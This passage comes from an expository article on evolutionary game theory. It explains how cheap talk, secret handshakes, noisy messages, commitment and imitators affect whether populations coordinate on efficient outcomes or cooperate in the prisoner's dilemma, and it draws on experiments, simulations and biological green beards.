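| Agranov, unequal payoffs | 2% | 27% | 28% |

In the equal-payoff game, senders announced the efficient action in 92 per cent of one-way messages, and both players almost always followed the message. With two-way messages, both players announced the efficient action in only 62 per cent of pairs, and players generally risked choosing it only when both had announced it. A second message gives the pair another chance to disagree. Each version had only around 20 people, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but other researchers have found the same ordering. In a stag hunt run by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, which Ellingsen and Östling review, the rate of efficient play was 52 per cent with one-way messages and 34 per cent with two-way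 messages.

The payoffs account for some of the variation. In the game that Cooper and colleagues used, the safe action pays the same whatever the other player does, so someone who means to play safe gains nothing by announcing the risky action. In an ordinary stag hunt, a rabbit hunter gains if the other player hunts stag, so he has a reason to announce stag even if he plans to hunt rabbit. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such an announcement carries no information. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested two-way messages in both kinds of game and found 70 per cent efficient play in the Cooper game but 19 per cent in the ordinary stag hunt. Gary Charness, however, found 86 per cent with one-way messages across three versions of the stag hunt, so Aumann's objection does not always hold in practice. Ellingsen and Östling describe both experiments.

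Larger groups can also use messages to coordinate. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) put 252 subjects into groups of nine. Each subject chose a number from 1 to 7, and everyone did best if all chose 7. Payoffs depended on a subject's own choice and on either the median or the lowest number in the group. In some sessions, subjects first sent a number to indicate what they planned to choose, then saw how many people had sent each number. These messages made the efficient outcome more common. The mix of messages changed from round to round, which Blume and Ortmann say could mean that subjects were trying to negotiate an equilibrium or to use secret handshakes, though they could not tell which.

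Agranov's unequal-payoff game comes closest to testing the common interest condition. The efficient outcome had the same total payoff as in the equal-payoff game, but only one of the two players gained by moving to it. In the one-way version, the player who stood to gain announced the efficient action 38 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the player with nothing to gain. Partners mostly followed the messages they received, so the rate of efficient play was low mainly because players often didn't propose it. Agranov attributes this to players taking the inequality into account, a motive absent from models in which people care only about their own payoffs.

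## When an inferior equilibrium survives communication

Both routes to the better equilibrium begin with an unused message. In Kim and Sobel's model, some message always goes unused eventually, and incumbents then drift towards a helpful response to it. In a single population, however, incumbents may keep using every message. Even if a message is unused, they may respond to it in a way that leaves anyone who sends it worse off.

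### When every message is in use

Incumbents can leave entrants without an unused message by babbling, that is, by sending messages at random. Suppose everyone in the GOOD/BAD game plays BAD and sends red or blue with equal probability. Entrants who use red as their handshake also play GOOD with incumbents who happen to send red, and earn nothing from them. These entrants average 1/2 against incumbents and 2 against each other, so they do better than incumbents only once they exceed a quarter of the population. With n equally common messages the barrier is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks as n grows because fewer incumbents send the entrants' message by chance, but never reaches zero. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), which studies players who can observe some of a partner's past behaviour, likewise notes that if the list of costless signals is finite, incumbents can send all of them, and cheap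 talk then has little effect on which outcomes can be equilibria.

Babbling gives only weak protection, though. An incumbent who always sends red earns 1, the same as one who sends both messages, so the population can drift until nobody sends blue. Mutants can then use blue as their secret handshake, as before.

Schlag found a pattern in which selection keeps both messages in use. Half the population sends red and half sends blue. Two players play BAD if their messages match and GOOD if they differ.

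| | Meets a red sender | Meets a blue sender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red sender** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Blue sender** | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Everyone averages 1.5, although 2 is available. To see that this is an ESS, consider which entrants could do as well against the incumbents. Someone who sends red will face BAD from red senders and GOOD from blue senders, and can earn 1.5 only by matching both. A red sender who played GOOD with everyone would average 1. The same reasoning applies to blue, so the only entrants who tie are those who follow the incumbents' rule but send red with some other probability r. Among themselves these entrants earn

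1 + 2r(1 − r),

which is below 1.5 unless r is exactly 1/2. Incumbents earn 1.5 against them whatever r is, so the second condition for an ESS holds. Entrants who all send red, for instance, earn only 1 from each other.

Neither message can drift out of use, because senders of the more common message meet each other too often and earn less. Schlag calls this "lock in". It requires a single population, since players who share a role in a two-population model never meet. Schlag also proves that in a common interest game, any inefficient evolutionarily stable set must use every message.

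Entrants who send red and play GOOD with everyone could still overturn the pattern if they made up more than a third of the population. They average 1 + e, where e is their share of the population, while incumbents average 1.5 − e/2. All-BAD had the same barrier without messages, and Hurkens and Schlag show that the barrier does not fall as the number of messages grows.

### How much more messages help

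A longer list of messages raises the payoff. If incumbents use n messages equally often and follow the same rule, two players send the same message with probability 1/n. When they do, they get 1 instead of 2, so the average payoff is 2 − 1/n, or 1.9 with ten messages and 1.99 with a hundred. The pattern is still an ESS, but the population loses very little by staying in it.

Games with more actions can have much worse equilibria. Suppose two players choose among three actions, and each gets a payoff of 10, 2 or 1 if they match, depending on the action, and nothing if they don't. Incumbents could play the worst action after identical messages and the second worst after different ones. This is an ESS, and its average payoff stays below 2 however many messages there are. But Hurkens and Schlag show that it becomes more fragile as the number of messages grows. Entrants who all send one message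 as their handshake do worse than incumbents only when they meet incumbents who send that message, and they get 10 from each other. With ten messages, an entrant share of less than 2 per cent is enough to invade.

For two-action coordination games, Banerjee and Weibull work out every payoff that a neutrally stable strategy can give. In the GOOD/BAD game with n messages, the possible payoffs are

1, 1.5, 1.67, 1.75, and so on up to 2 − 1/n, together with 2.

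Schlag's pattern gives the highest of the inefficient payoffs. The others come from the same pattern played with only some of the messages. Banerjee and Weibull call a group of messages "polite" if players who send different messages from the group play GOOD and players who send the same one play BAD. A polite group of k equally common messages gives an average payoff of 2 − 1/k.

A small example shows why payoffs between these values are unstable. Five equally common messages form a ring, and players choose GOOD if their messages are neighbours and BAD otherwise. Everyone meets a neighbouring message two times in five and averages 1.4, and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. But a few entrants could send only two neighbouring messages, each half the time, and otherwise act like incumbents. Incumbents and entrants would earn 1.4 from each other, while entrants would earn 1.5 among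 themselves and spread. An inefficient population is also unstable if any message in use leads to GOOD when it meets itself, because entrants could all send that message and earn 2 from one another.

As the number of messages grows, every old payoff remains possible and each new one lies closer to 2, so the payoffs cluster only around the efficient one. This prediction is much sharper than those of the usual refinements. Banerjee and Weibull show that, with enough messages, even equilibria that survive every kind of small mistake in players' choices can come arbitrarily close to any payoff between 2/3 and 2.

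Banerjee and Weibull find that no strategy is an ESS once there are two or more messages, which seems to contradict Schlag's result. But their definition of a strategy differs from his. Their strategies include plans for what a player would do after sending a message that the player never sends, and two strategies that differ only in such a plan always tie. Schlag leaves these plans out, as does the model of cheap talk described earlier.

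Real languages have no fixed list of messages, but inferior equilibria can survive even when the list is infinite. Banerjee and Weibull find that an infinite list allows exactly the payoffs that finite lists approach, including 1 and 1.5. Incumbents who use only two messages can remain neutrally stable if they deter people from sending the others. Schlag accepts that the inefficient ESS is most plausible when people have little time to talk and few things to say, and offers it mainly as a caution that cheap talk alone can't explain efficiency. However, Hurkens and Schlag find that a second round of talk does not remove it.

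### Punishing unused messages

Deterrence works even when everyone in the population sends red and plays BAD. Incumbents can respond to blue as they would to a visible handshake, by playing GOOD with probability 1/3 and BAD with probability 2/3. A blue sender then earns at most 2/3, compared with 1 from sending red.

All-BAD is then neutrally stable. An entrant who ever sends blue loses 1/3 each time it does so against an incumbent, which outweighs any gain from meeting other entrants as long as entrants are rare. An entrant who sends only red has to play BAD with red senders to avoid a loss, and so behaves like an incumbent.

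This also works without randomising if a third of the incumbents always answer blue with GOOD and the rest always answer with BAD. Other shares work too. If a share s answers with GOOD, a blue sender gets 2s from incumbents by playing GOOD and 1 − s by playing BAD, and both are below 1 whenever s lies between zero and one half. The sender's best payoff against incumbents is lowest when s is one third. Wärneryd's proof that inefficient pure strategies are unstable does not cover these populations, because s must be zero or one when everyone uses the same pure strategy.

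In the stag hunt, the threat of punishment cannot protect the inferior equilibrium. A hunter who sends an unused message and hunts rabbits gets 7 if the other player hunts rabbits and 8 if the other hunts stag, so no response can hold him below the 7 that everyone already gets. Banerjee and Weibull's general condition is that the inferior equilibrium must give a player more than the lowest payoff to which others can hold him. The stag hunt fails this condition, so the equilibrium in which everyone hunts rabbits can survive only while every message stays in use.

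Even in the GOOD/BAD game the punishment is fragile, because s can drift while nobody sends blue. If s reaches zero, the recognition route opens, and if it passes one half, the drift route opens. If s starts at one third and drifts without bias, it will reach one half before zero about two times in three.

Failed invasions speed this up. An entrant who sends blue and plays GOOD gives 2 to incumbents who answer with GOOD and nothing to the others, which raises s. If the entrant plays BAD instead, incumbents who answer with BAD do better, which lowers s. Selection never pushes the population back towards the mixture that punishes entrants most effectively.

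Under the replicator dynamics, a population in a neutrally stable state stays close to it after any single small shock, but a long series of shocks can carry it away. Banerjee and Weibull therefore treat neutral stability as a test for the medium run, in which this much drift is unlikely, and evolutionary stability as a test for the very long run. They cite Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, who argue that the medium run is often the more useful horizon in economics. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) describes this medium-run interpretation of neutral stability as the common one and applies it to equilibria in which players with private preferences punish anyone who proposes a change.

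### Noisy messages

Incumbents can keep up the punishment without lowering their payoffs only because they never receive the message "blue". Bhaskar (1998), in *Noisy communication and the evolution of cooperation*, assumes instead that a player sometimes receives a different message from the one sent, without the sender knowing.

Suppose everyone sends red and plays BAD on hearing it, but 2 per cent of red messages arrive as blue. An incumbent who hears blue is almost certainly facing another incumbent who sent red and is about to play BAD, so the best reply is BAD. Incumbents who punish blue by playing GOOD a third of the time lose about 0.007 per meeting. Without errors, the punishment would not affect incumbents' payoffs. With them, selection gradually removes it because of this small loss, and incumbents come to answer blue with BAD. Entrants can then use blue to recognise one another.

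Noise also hurts the entrants, who will sometimes hear blue from an incumbent and waste GOOD on them. In this example, the entrants must make up slightly under 2 per cent of the population to do better than the incumbents. If they used a message that people hear by mistake only once in 10,000 times, they would need only about 0.01 per cent. Vyrastekova (2002), in *Efficiency versus Risk Dominance in an Evolutionary Model with Cheap Talk*, reports that Bhaskar allows infinitely many messages and lets the noise shrink to zero. With infinitely many messages, there are always some that people hear by mistake as rarely as the entrants need.

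Bhaskar concludes that any neutrally stable strategy is efficient. Noise alone would not guarantee this, because Schlag's pattern uses every message and so does not depend on punishing unused ones. Banerjee and Weibull point out that Bhaskar also lets players know their position in the game, such as first or second player, and act on it. Entrants can then send red when they are first and blue when they are second. They earn 1.5 against incumbents, as everyone does, but when they meet each other their messages always differ, so they always play GOOD and get 2. Letting players condition on position, without noise, reduces the neutrally stable payoffs in the GOOD/BAD game to 1 and 2, and noise is needed to eliminate the payoff of 1.

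Differences in the players' positions rule out inefficient outcomes only if they are completely reliable. Hurkens and Schlag consider players who each receive a private signal before they talk, for example about who arrived first. If the two can never receive the same signal, only efficient outcomes are evolutionarily stable. If there is some chance that both receive the first signal and some chance that both receive the second, however small, the inefficient patterns in which everybody ignores the signals are stable again.

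### Commitment and staying away

In one version of Hurkens and Schlag's model, a player can publicly commit to an action instead of sending a message. The efficient outcome is then the only evolutionarily stable one in a pure coordination game, where players earn something only by matching their actions.

Commitment succeeds because nobody in a stable inefficient population already commits to GOOD. Two players committed to GOOD always get 2 from each other, so their strategy would spread if it did as well against incumbents as the incumbents' own strategy does. Since nobody commits, selection does not act on how incumbents would respond to someone who did. Their response can drift to GOOD, after which anyone who commits earns 2. The same drift helps when a message is unused, but an ordinary message can remain in use because its senders need not play GOOD with each other. In Schlag's pattern,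 two players who both send red play BAD.

An inefficient equilibrium does not survive if players can visibly opt out of communication and choose an action without hearing any message. If everyone in an inefficient population takes part, no one ever has to respond to a player who opts out, so the incumbents' planned response can drift to GOOD. Players then do better by opting out and playing GOOD. If instead everyone opts out and plays BAD, taking part can serve as the handshake. A few players can take part, playing BAD with those who opt out and GOOD with each other. One available message is enough, because taking part is itself the signal. Hurkens and Schlag (2003), in *Evolutionary insights on the willingness to communicate*, find that efficiency is guaranteed only if players are free not to take part.

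If players miss the talks by accident rather than by choice, an inefficient ESS always exists. In this ESS, they play BAD whenever somebody is missing and follow Schlag's pattern otherwise.

Under partial commitment, the two messages are announcements of GOOD and BAD, and each announcement binds its sender with a fixed probability that does not depend on what the sender wants. In the GOOD/BAD game, only the efficient outcome is stable when that probability is between 1/3 and 1/2. Below 1/3, the announcements are so much like ordinary cheap talk that Schlag's pattern survives. Above 1/2, the game is so much like one without talk that everyone announcing and playing BAD is stable. More than half of them are bound to play BAD, so a person who announces GOOD averages less than 1 even if all the others would like to play GOOD too.

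Commitment can also lower payoffs when players need to choose different actions. Suppose one task pays 2 and the other pays 1, but only if the players take different tasks. With enough messages and no commitment, there is an ESS in which players take each task about equally often and earn close to 1.5 on average. Once players can commit to a task, some will always claim the better one, and Hurkens and Schlag show that no evolutionarily stable outcome can pay more than 4/3.

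### Time and risk

The arguments so far compare a population with a few entrants, then let selection or drift act for as long as necessary. In other models, many people can make mistakes at once, and the question is where the population spends most of its time. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published one such model in 1993, and Peyton Young published another that year. Neither model includes communication, and both select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-action coordination games.

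In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either action. In the GOOD/BAD game, that action is GOOD, which has an average payoff of 1, compared with 1/2 for BAD. In Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, hunting stag averages 4.5 and hunting rabbits averages 7.5, so the inefficient equilibrium is risk-dominant.

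In a population of 80 hunters, each normally chooses the best reply to what the others last did but occasionally makes a mistake. If all hunt rabbits, about 70 have to hunt stag by mistake at the same time before stag becomes the best reply. If all hunt stag, about ten simultaneous mistakes are enough to make rabbits the best reply. When mistakes become ten times rarer, ten simultaneous ones become about 10¹⁰ times rarer, and 70 become about 10⁷⁰ times rarer. As the mistake rate approaches zero, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting rabbits.

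The cheap-talk results do not take risk dominance into account. Banerjee and Weibull (1996), in *Neutrally Stable Outcomes in Cheap Talk Games*, an earlier version of their paper, state that the set of stable payoffs does not depend on which equilibrium is risk-dominant. Risk comes from the chance of a mismatch, and the entrants who matter in these arguments always match the incumbents. The 1991 models that combined messages with rare mistakes did not settle whether risk dominance matters, because they dealt with pure coordination games. In such games with two actions, the efficient equilibrium is always also risk-dominant.

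In Vyrastekova's model, people in a finite population copy whichever strategy earned the most in the last round, with rare mistakes. Some are babblers, who send every message equally often and always take the same action. The others are talkers, each of whom has a favourite message. In the stag hunt, a talker hunts stag with anyone who sends that message and hunts rabbits with everyone else. When a babbler who hunts rabbits happens to send a talker's message, the talker hunts stag alone and catches nothing.

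Longer lists make these accidents less common. Applied to the stag hunt, with a large population, Vyrastekova's payoffs give the following thresholds.

| Messages | Talkers needed to displace rabbit-hunting babblers | Rabbit-hunting babblers needed to displace talkers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 58% | 42% |
| 5 | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |

With two or three messages, the rabbit hunters are harder to displace, and the population spends nearly all its time at the inefficient equilibrium, as it would without talk. With five or more, it spends nearly all its time at the efficient one. In general, efficiency requires the number of messages to exceed a/b, where a is how much more the rabbit hunter gets than the stag hunter in a mismatch, and b is how much more each player gets when both hunt stag than when both hunt rabbits. Here a/b is 8/2, or four. In the GOOD/BAD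 game both players get nothing from a mismatch, so two messages are always enough.

This result is a better guide than the earlier ones to when talk can overcome risk, but Vyrastekova obtains it by allowing only a few strategies, which exclude punishing an unused message and following Schlag's pattern. Vyrastekova also describes a model by Andreas Blume in which two populations revise their strategies simultaneously. There too, one-way talk secures the speakers' favourite outcome only if that outcome is not too risky. With two-way talk, Blume recovers efficiency whatever the risk, but has to add a small bonus for players who use a particular message to stand for an equilibrium. Risk matters in both models because many people can change strategy at once and may fail to match. Kim and Sobel avoid this problem by letting only one person change at a time.

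More messages also shorten the time a population can expect to spend in the inferior equilibrium. Among the 80 hunters, leaving the rabbit equilibrium takes about 70 simultaneous mistakes without communication but only about three with a hundred messages, although those three hunters would have to happen to send the same message. Banerjee and Weibull's analysis doesn't allow such comparisons, because it identifies the stable payoffs but not how likely a population is to end up at each. They suggest that estimating those likelihoods may take a good deal of computer simulation.

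## Imitators and the prisoner's dilemma

A handshake can take a small group of entrants to any outcome that gives them a higher payoff than the incumbents get, but it keeps them there only if that outcome is an equilibrium. Suppose handshakers use action z with each other, and another action y earns more against z than z does. A player who gives the signal and then uses y earns more from handshakers than they earn from one another, and so spreads at their expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, z is cooperation and y is defection, but the GOOD/BAD game has no such y.

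*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for players who can deceive one another. Efficiency is still necessary for an outcome to be stable, but it is not sufficient.

### The imitation cycle

Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Ordinary defectors never give the signal and always defect. Handshakers give the signal, cooperate with anyone else who gives it and defect against everyone else. Imitators give the signal and always defect.

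| | Meets a defector | Meets a handshaker | Meets an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defector earns** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Handshaker earns** | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Imitator earns** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If handshakers make up a share h of the population and imitators a share m, the average payoffs are

- 1 for defectors;
- 1 + 2h − m for handshakers;
- 1 + 4h for imitators.

Before any imitators appear, handshakers score 2h more than defectors, so they spread from any starting share. Once imitators appear, the imitators score 2h + m more than handshakers, which is positive in every mixture. Handshakers still score more than defectors at first, but they score less once imitators outnumber handshakers by more than two to one.

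The collapse is much faster than the rise, because rare handshakers hardly ever meet each other, whereas rare imitators meet handshakers almost all the time. With time measured as before, handshakers who start at 1 per cent of a population of defectors take about 51 units to reach half of it, while imitators who start at 1 per cent of a population of handshakers take about 2.5.

Once the handshakers are gone, imitators earn 1, the same as ordinary defectors. The old signal is now useless, because anyone who cooperated with players who send it would get 0 from the imitators. The population keeps defecting until a few entrants arrive with a signal that nobody else uses, and then the cycle can begin again.

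### How often the population cooperates

*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) studies this cycle in a population where new strategies arise by mutation. Before each round, mutants can send a signal, which may reduce their payoff, and then choose their action based on whether the opponent sent the same signal.

A signal cost affects both halves of the cycle. If the signal costs 0.1, imitators who have taken over the population earn only 0.9, while a defector who doesn't send it earns 1. The signal therefore disappears, and later handshakers can use it again. But the cost also creates a barrier for handshakers, as in the GOOD/BAD game. Here they must make up more than 5 per cent of the population to spread. In a finite population, a few mutants can sometimes overcome a barrier of this size by chance.

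Wiseman and Yilankaya ask what share of the time the population cooperates as mutation becomes very rare. Takeovers then occupy almost none of the time, so the share depends on how long cooperation and defection each last before a successful mutant arrives. A handshaker with a fresh signal can take over a population of defectors, and an imitator can take over a population of handshakers. If these two mutants were equally likely to arrive and to succeed, cooperation and defection would last equally long on average, and the population would cooperate half the time. The 1999 draft gives this figure, but the version published in 2001 states only that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time.

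Wiseman and Yilankaya also ran simulations in which mutation was not vanishingly rare, and found that cooperation could last for long periods. Cooperation was generally more common when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection, and when a lone defector gained little. But raising the payoff to a lone defector sometimes led to more cooperation, which surprised them.

Populations also cycle in other models of the dilemma. *Coevolution of Cooperation, Preferences, and Cooperative Signals in Social Dilemmas* (2019) proves that a version with signals and varied preferences has a cooperative equilibrium made up of limit cycles, which are loops that a population keeps following. Cooperation persists in that model because the makeup of the population keeps changing.

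*Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (Nautilus, 2026) is an interview with the physicist Alexandre Morozov about a model he built with Alexander Feigel. Players in the model recognise which group an opponent belongs to and may cooperate with some groups but not others. If players can't make this distinction, everyone is defecting after about 500 generations. If they can, one group whose members cooperate with each other may dominate for a long time, until a new mutant outcompetes it and a chaotic transition follows. The model supports the idea that recognition can start cooperation, but it does not test recognition against imitators, because players can't disguise themselves. Morozov leaves deception to future research.

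### More signals

An imitator has to use the signal that cooperators currently use, but a new group of handshakers can use any other. In *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) examine how the number of signals affects cooperation in a finite population by calculating how much time the population spends in each state. The signals have no meaning at first, and players come to discriminate between them as the population evolves. More signals help cooperative strategies, because cooperators can use them to predict what others will do and avoid being cheated.

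A strategy combines one of n signals with one of 2ⁿ rules for responding to the other player's signal, so there are n × 2ⁿ strategies. Suppose a mutant picks one at random. If everyone else sends the same signal and defects, a mutant starts a new handshake by sending a different signal, cooperating with those who send it and defecting against the incumbents. If everyone else sends the same signal and cooperates, a mutant imitates them by sending that signal and defecting against those who send it.

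| Signals | Chance that a mutant starts a new handshake | Chance that a mutant imitates the current one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 5% |

These chances don't include how likely each mutant is to spread. A lone handshaker has nobody to cooperate with, so handshakers must first become more common by chance, while a lone imitator benefits immediately. More signals also give defectors other ways to invade, because responses to unused signals can drift towards cooperation, as in Kim and Sobel's version of the dilemma.

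Salahshour (2019), in *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation*, finds this sort of drift in simulations of the dilemma with costly signals. At any moment some signals are rare. A strategy loses little by cooperating with a rare signal, so strategies that do this can become more common. Close to half of the planned responses in the population were cooperative, but the most common result of a meeting was usually that one player cooperated and the other defected.

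Similar effects appear when players compare visible traits instead of sending messages. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) cites models in which individuals help those who resemble them, and notes that these models can produce a continual turnover of cooperative types. It also discusses an earlier model, which suggests that cooperation evolves more easily when individuals can differ in more ways.

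### Cheap talk between neighbours

Imitators gain less when players meet only their neighbours. A few imitators can exploit the handshakers next to them, but as imitators multiply, more of their neighbours are imitators too. Handshakers can also form clusters in which most meetings are cooperative.

In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song, Shen and Han (2025) simulate 40,000 players on a square grid. Each plays with four neighbours and tends to copy neighbours who get higher payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + r, and the cooperator gets −r, so a larger r makes cooperation harder to sustain. Before playing, each player either announces an intention to cooperate or stays silent.

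The model has four strategies. Unconditional cooperators announce and always cooperate, while silent defectors don't announce and always defect. The other two are handshakers and imitators, which use the announcement as their signal. Both have a reasoning penalty subtracted from their payoffs, on the assumption that conditional or deceptive behaviour takes more thought.

In a population where anyone can meet anyone, cheap talk fails to sustain cooperation unless selection is weak. When r is 0.2 and selection is strong, imitators take over if reasoning doesn't reduce payoffs, and silent defectors take over if it reduces them by 0.1. On the grid, cooperation can survive at the same r.

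| Reasoning cost, with r = 0.2 | Main strategies on the grid |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Imitators |
| Up to about 0.14 | Handshakers, imitators, silent defectors |
| About 0.14 to 0.16 | All four |
| About 0.16 to 0.26 | Handshakers, unconditional cooperators, silent defectors |
| Above about 0.27 | Silent defectors |

A moderate reasoning cost helps because it drives out the imitators. The remaining three strategies then replace one another in a cycle on the grid. Handshakers displace silent defectors, unconditional cooperators displace handshakers because they avoid the reasoning cost, and silent defectors displace unconditional cooperators. When r is only 0.02, some cooperation survives even with a reasoning cost of 0.3, but at that level the handshakers have died out and unconditional cooperators survive without talk, by clustering.

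The result depends heavily on the payoff penalty for reasoning. Imitators incur it even though they defect whatever they hear, while silent defectors avoid it. Without this penalty, handshakers persist only if r is about 0.02 or less.

The 2025 model also leaves out four of the eight possible strategies. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) includes all eight. Cooperation is still low when any player can meet any other. On the grid, though, it is high for r up to about 0.3 and reasoning costs up to about 0.25, whereas with only four strategies it falls quickly once r passes 0.15.

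One of the added strategies makes much of the difference. Song, Ogbo and colleagues call it suspicious cooperation. These players stay silent, cooperate with others who are silent and defect against anyone who announces an intention to cooperate. This looks perverse, but it is a handshake in which silence is the signal. The four-strategy model had only one handshake, while the full model has two, and at low r the population can move between them:

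1. Handshakers who use the announcement displace silent defectors.
2. Unconditional cooperators displace these handshakers by saving the reasoning cost.
3. Suspicious cooperators displace the unconditional cooperators by defecting against their announcements.
4. Silent defectors displace the suspicious cooperators by imitating their silence.

With r at 0.02 and a reasoning cost of 0.06, this cycle keeps all four strategies in the population. Imitators who use the announcement reduce cooperation more when r is 0.2. Cooperation then dips at a reasoning cost of around 0.1, where imitators invade the handshakers and silent defectors displace the imitators. It recovers by 0.18, when the reasoning cost is too high for imitation to be worthwhile, and collapses above 0.25.

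These are mild dilemmas. In the earlier example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 more by defecting than by cooperating. Mutual cooperation also pays each player 2 more than mutual defection. Both grid models set this second difference to 1, so the gain from defecting would also be 1, more than three times the level at which high cooperation ends. Both models also assume that players never mishear a signal.

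### Green beards in living organisms

An organism that had a green beard but lacked the generosity would be the biological equivalent of an imitator. Whether such an organism can arise depends partly on how closely the signal and the behaviour are inherited together.

Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported a green beard in the red fire ant in 1998. They found that in colonies with several queens, every egg-laying queen carried two variants, B and b, of the gene Gp-9. When queens with two copies of B began to reproduce, workers killed them, and most of the killers carried b. Queens with two copies of b died young for other reasons. Workers seem to identify the queens by smell. This green beard works by harming those who lack it rather than by helping those who have it, as in Hamilton's example.

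Geneticists later found that b belongs to a long stretch of chromosome with hundreds of genes that ants nearly always inherit together. A cheat would need the smell that protects a queen without the genes that lead workers to kill, and this combination is hard to produce when the genes are inherited together. Keller and Ross showed that the killing happens and which workers do it, but they did not find a cheat of this kind.

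In brewer's yeast, the signal and the behaviour are even harder to separate. Scott Smukalla and colleagues showed in 2008 that a gene called FLO1 produces a surface protein that makes cells stick together in clumps. The clumps protected the cells from alcohol and antimicrobial chemicals, but cells that made the protein grew more slowly. These cells stuck preferentially to one another, even when the rest of their genes differed. Cells without the protein were free riders that avoided the slower growth, but they lacked the signal and were less likely to get into the clumps. A true imitator would have to display the protein without sticking to other cells, which is difficult because the protein itself causes the sticking.

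In both cases the biology restricts imitation, whereas in Robson's model any player can combine the signal with any behaviour. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* points out that real recognition can also be a matter of degree, so an organism may help another without a perfect match.

### Is cooperation inevitable in the repeated dilemma?

Tit for tat takes away the imitator's advantage when the same two players meet repeatedly, which supports the prediction in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* that cooperation will eventually evolve. A population can even move away from universal defection without a signal. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, matches last ten rounds on average, and some players defect in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. While everyone else always defects, these copiers earn the same as the rest, so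 their share can drift upwards. A tit for tat player who meets a copier alternates between 0 and 5 and earns about 24 per match on average, compared with 10 for each of two players who always defect. Once there are enough copiers, tit for tat can spread.

Drift can also undo cooperation. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, prove that when matches are likely enough to continue, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be invaded in two steps. One mutant drifts in because it does as well as the incumbents, and its presence then gives a second mutant an advantage. For example, unconditional cooperators can drift into a population playing tit for tat, which lets defectors back in. Because the theorem covers every equilibrium, replacing tit for tat with a cleverer strategy does not solve the problem.

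*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports simulations that agree with the theorem. Populations move between equilibria with different levels of cooperation, regardless of how the programmer represents the strategies. In 1993 Fogel evolved cooperation from a population of defectors, but most runs lasted 200 generations and the longest about 1,000, which was too short to establish whether cooperation would later collapse. In 1991 Lindgren had found cycles in simulations that ran for up to 90,000 generations.

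Handshakes can still make cooperation last longer. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) compares 164 strategies for the repeated dilemma in simulated finite populations. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes, some of which evolved without being designed. In a repeated game, players can use their opening moves as the signal, but doing so lowers their payoffs. Suppose handshakers cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, then play tit for tat if the other player did the same and defect otherwise. They average 28.2 against each other but only 9 against players who always defect. Those defectors get 14 against handshakers and 10 against one another. The handshakers therefore need about 6.6 per cent of the population before they can spread, a barrier that Robson's costless signal avoids.

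The theorem also allows a more favourable result when players make mistakes. Like noisy messages, mistakes can activate a normally unused part of a strategy, so selection can act on it. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin used very rare mistakes in a 1990 model, and Binmore and Samuelson used a small cost of complexity in 1992. Both pairs found that evolutionary stability favours cooperation under their assumptions. Mistakes don't guarantee lasting cooperation, however, since Lindgren's players made them occasionally and still went through cycles.

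Robson's argument explains well how cooperation can begin, and repetition protects cooperation from the simplest imitators. The stronger claim that cooperation is inevitable and then permanent does not hold in general. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise than on how sophisticated the players are.

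## Recognition without messages

Entrants who can't tell one another from incumbents have to treat everyone alike, so in the GOOD/BAD game they face the one-third barrier again. The handshake therefore depends on recognition, but the payoff calculation doesn't require a message. Entrants might instead recognise one another by their preferences, their past conduct or their ability to act together.

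### Visible preferences

Some economists assume that evolution shapes people's preferences and that people then act on those preferences. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allow players of a symmetric game to have any preferences over its outcomes. Each player chooses the best action according to their own preferences, but the game's payoffs determine which preferences spread.

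If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn more if everyone used it. Otherwise, entrants could invade using a secret handshake. For example, a few entrants to an all-BAD population might be indifferent between all outcomes. Any action is a best reply for them, so they can play BAD with incumbents and GOOD with each other. They earn 1 + e, as Robson's entrants do.

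Visible preferences also prevent the imitation that undoes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because players can see when someone wishes to exploit cooperators. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and incumbents are willing to cooperate only with someone who is certain to cooperate too. Incumbents earn 3 with each other. A selfish entrant always wants to defect, so incumbents defect against it and it earns 1. An entrant can obtain cooperation only by being certain to return it, which pays at most 3, so no entrant does better than the incumbents. This holds even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the game's payoffs.

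When preferences are hidden, entrants cannot recognize each other. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that a stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the payoff game, and that every strict equilibrium is stable, including inefficient ones such as all-BAD and all-defect.

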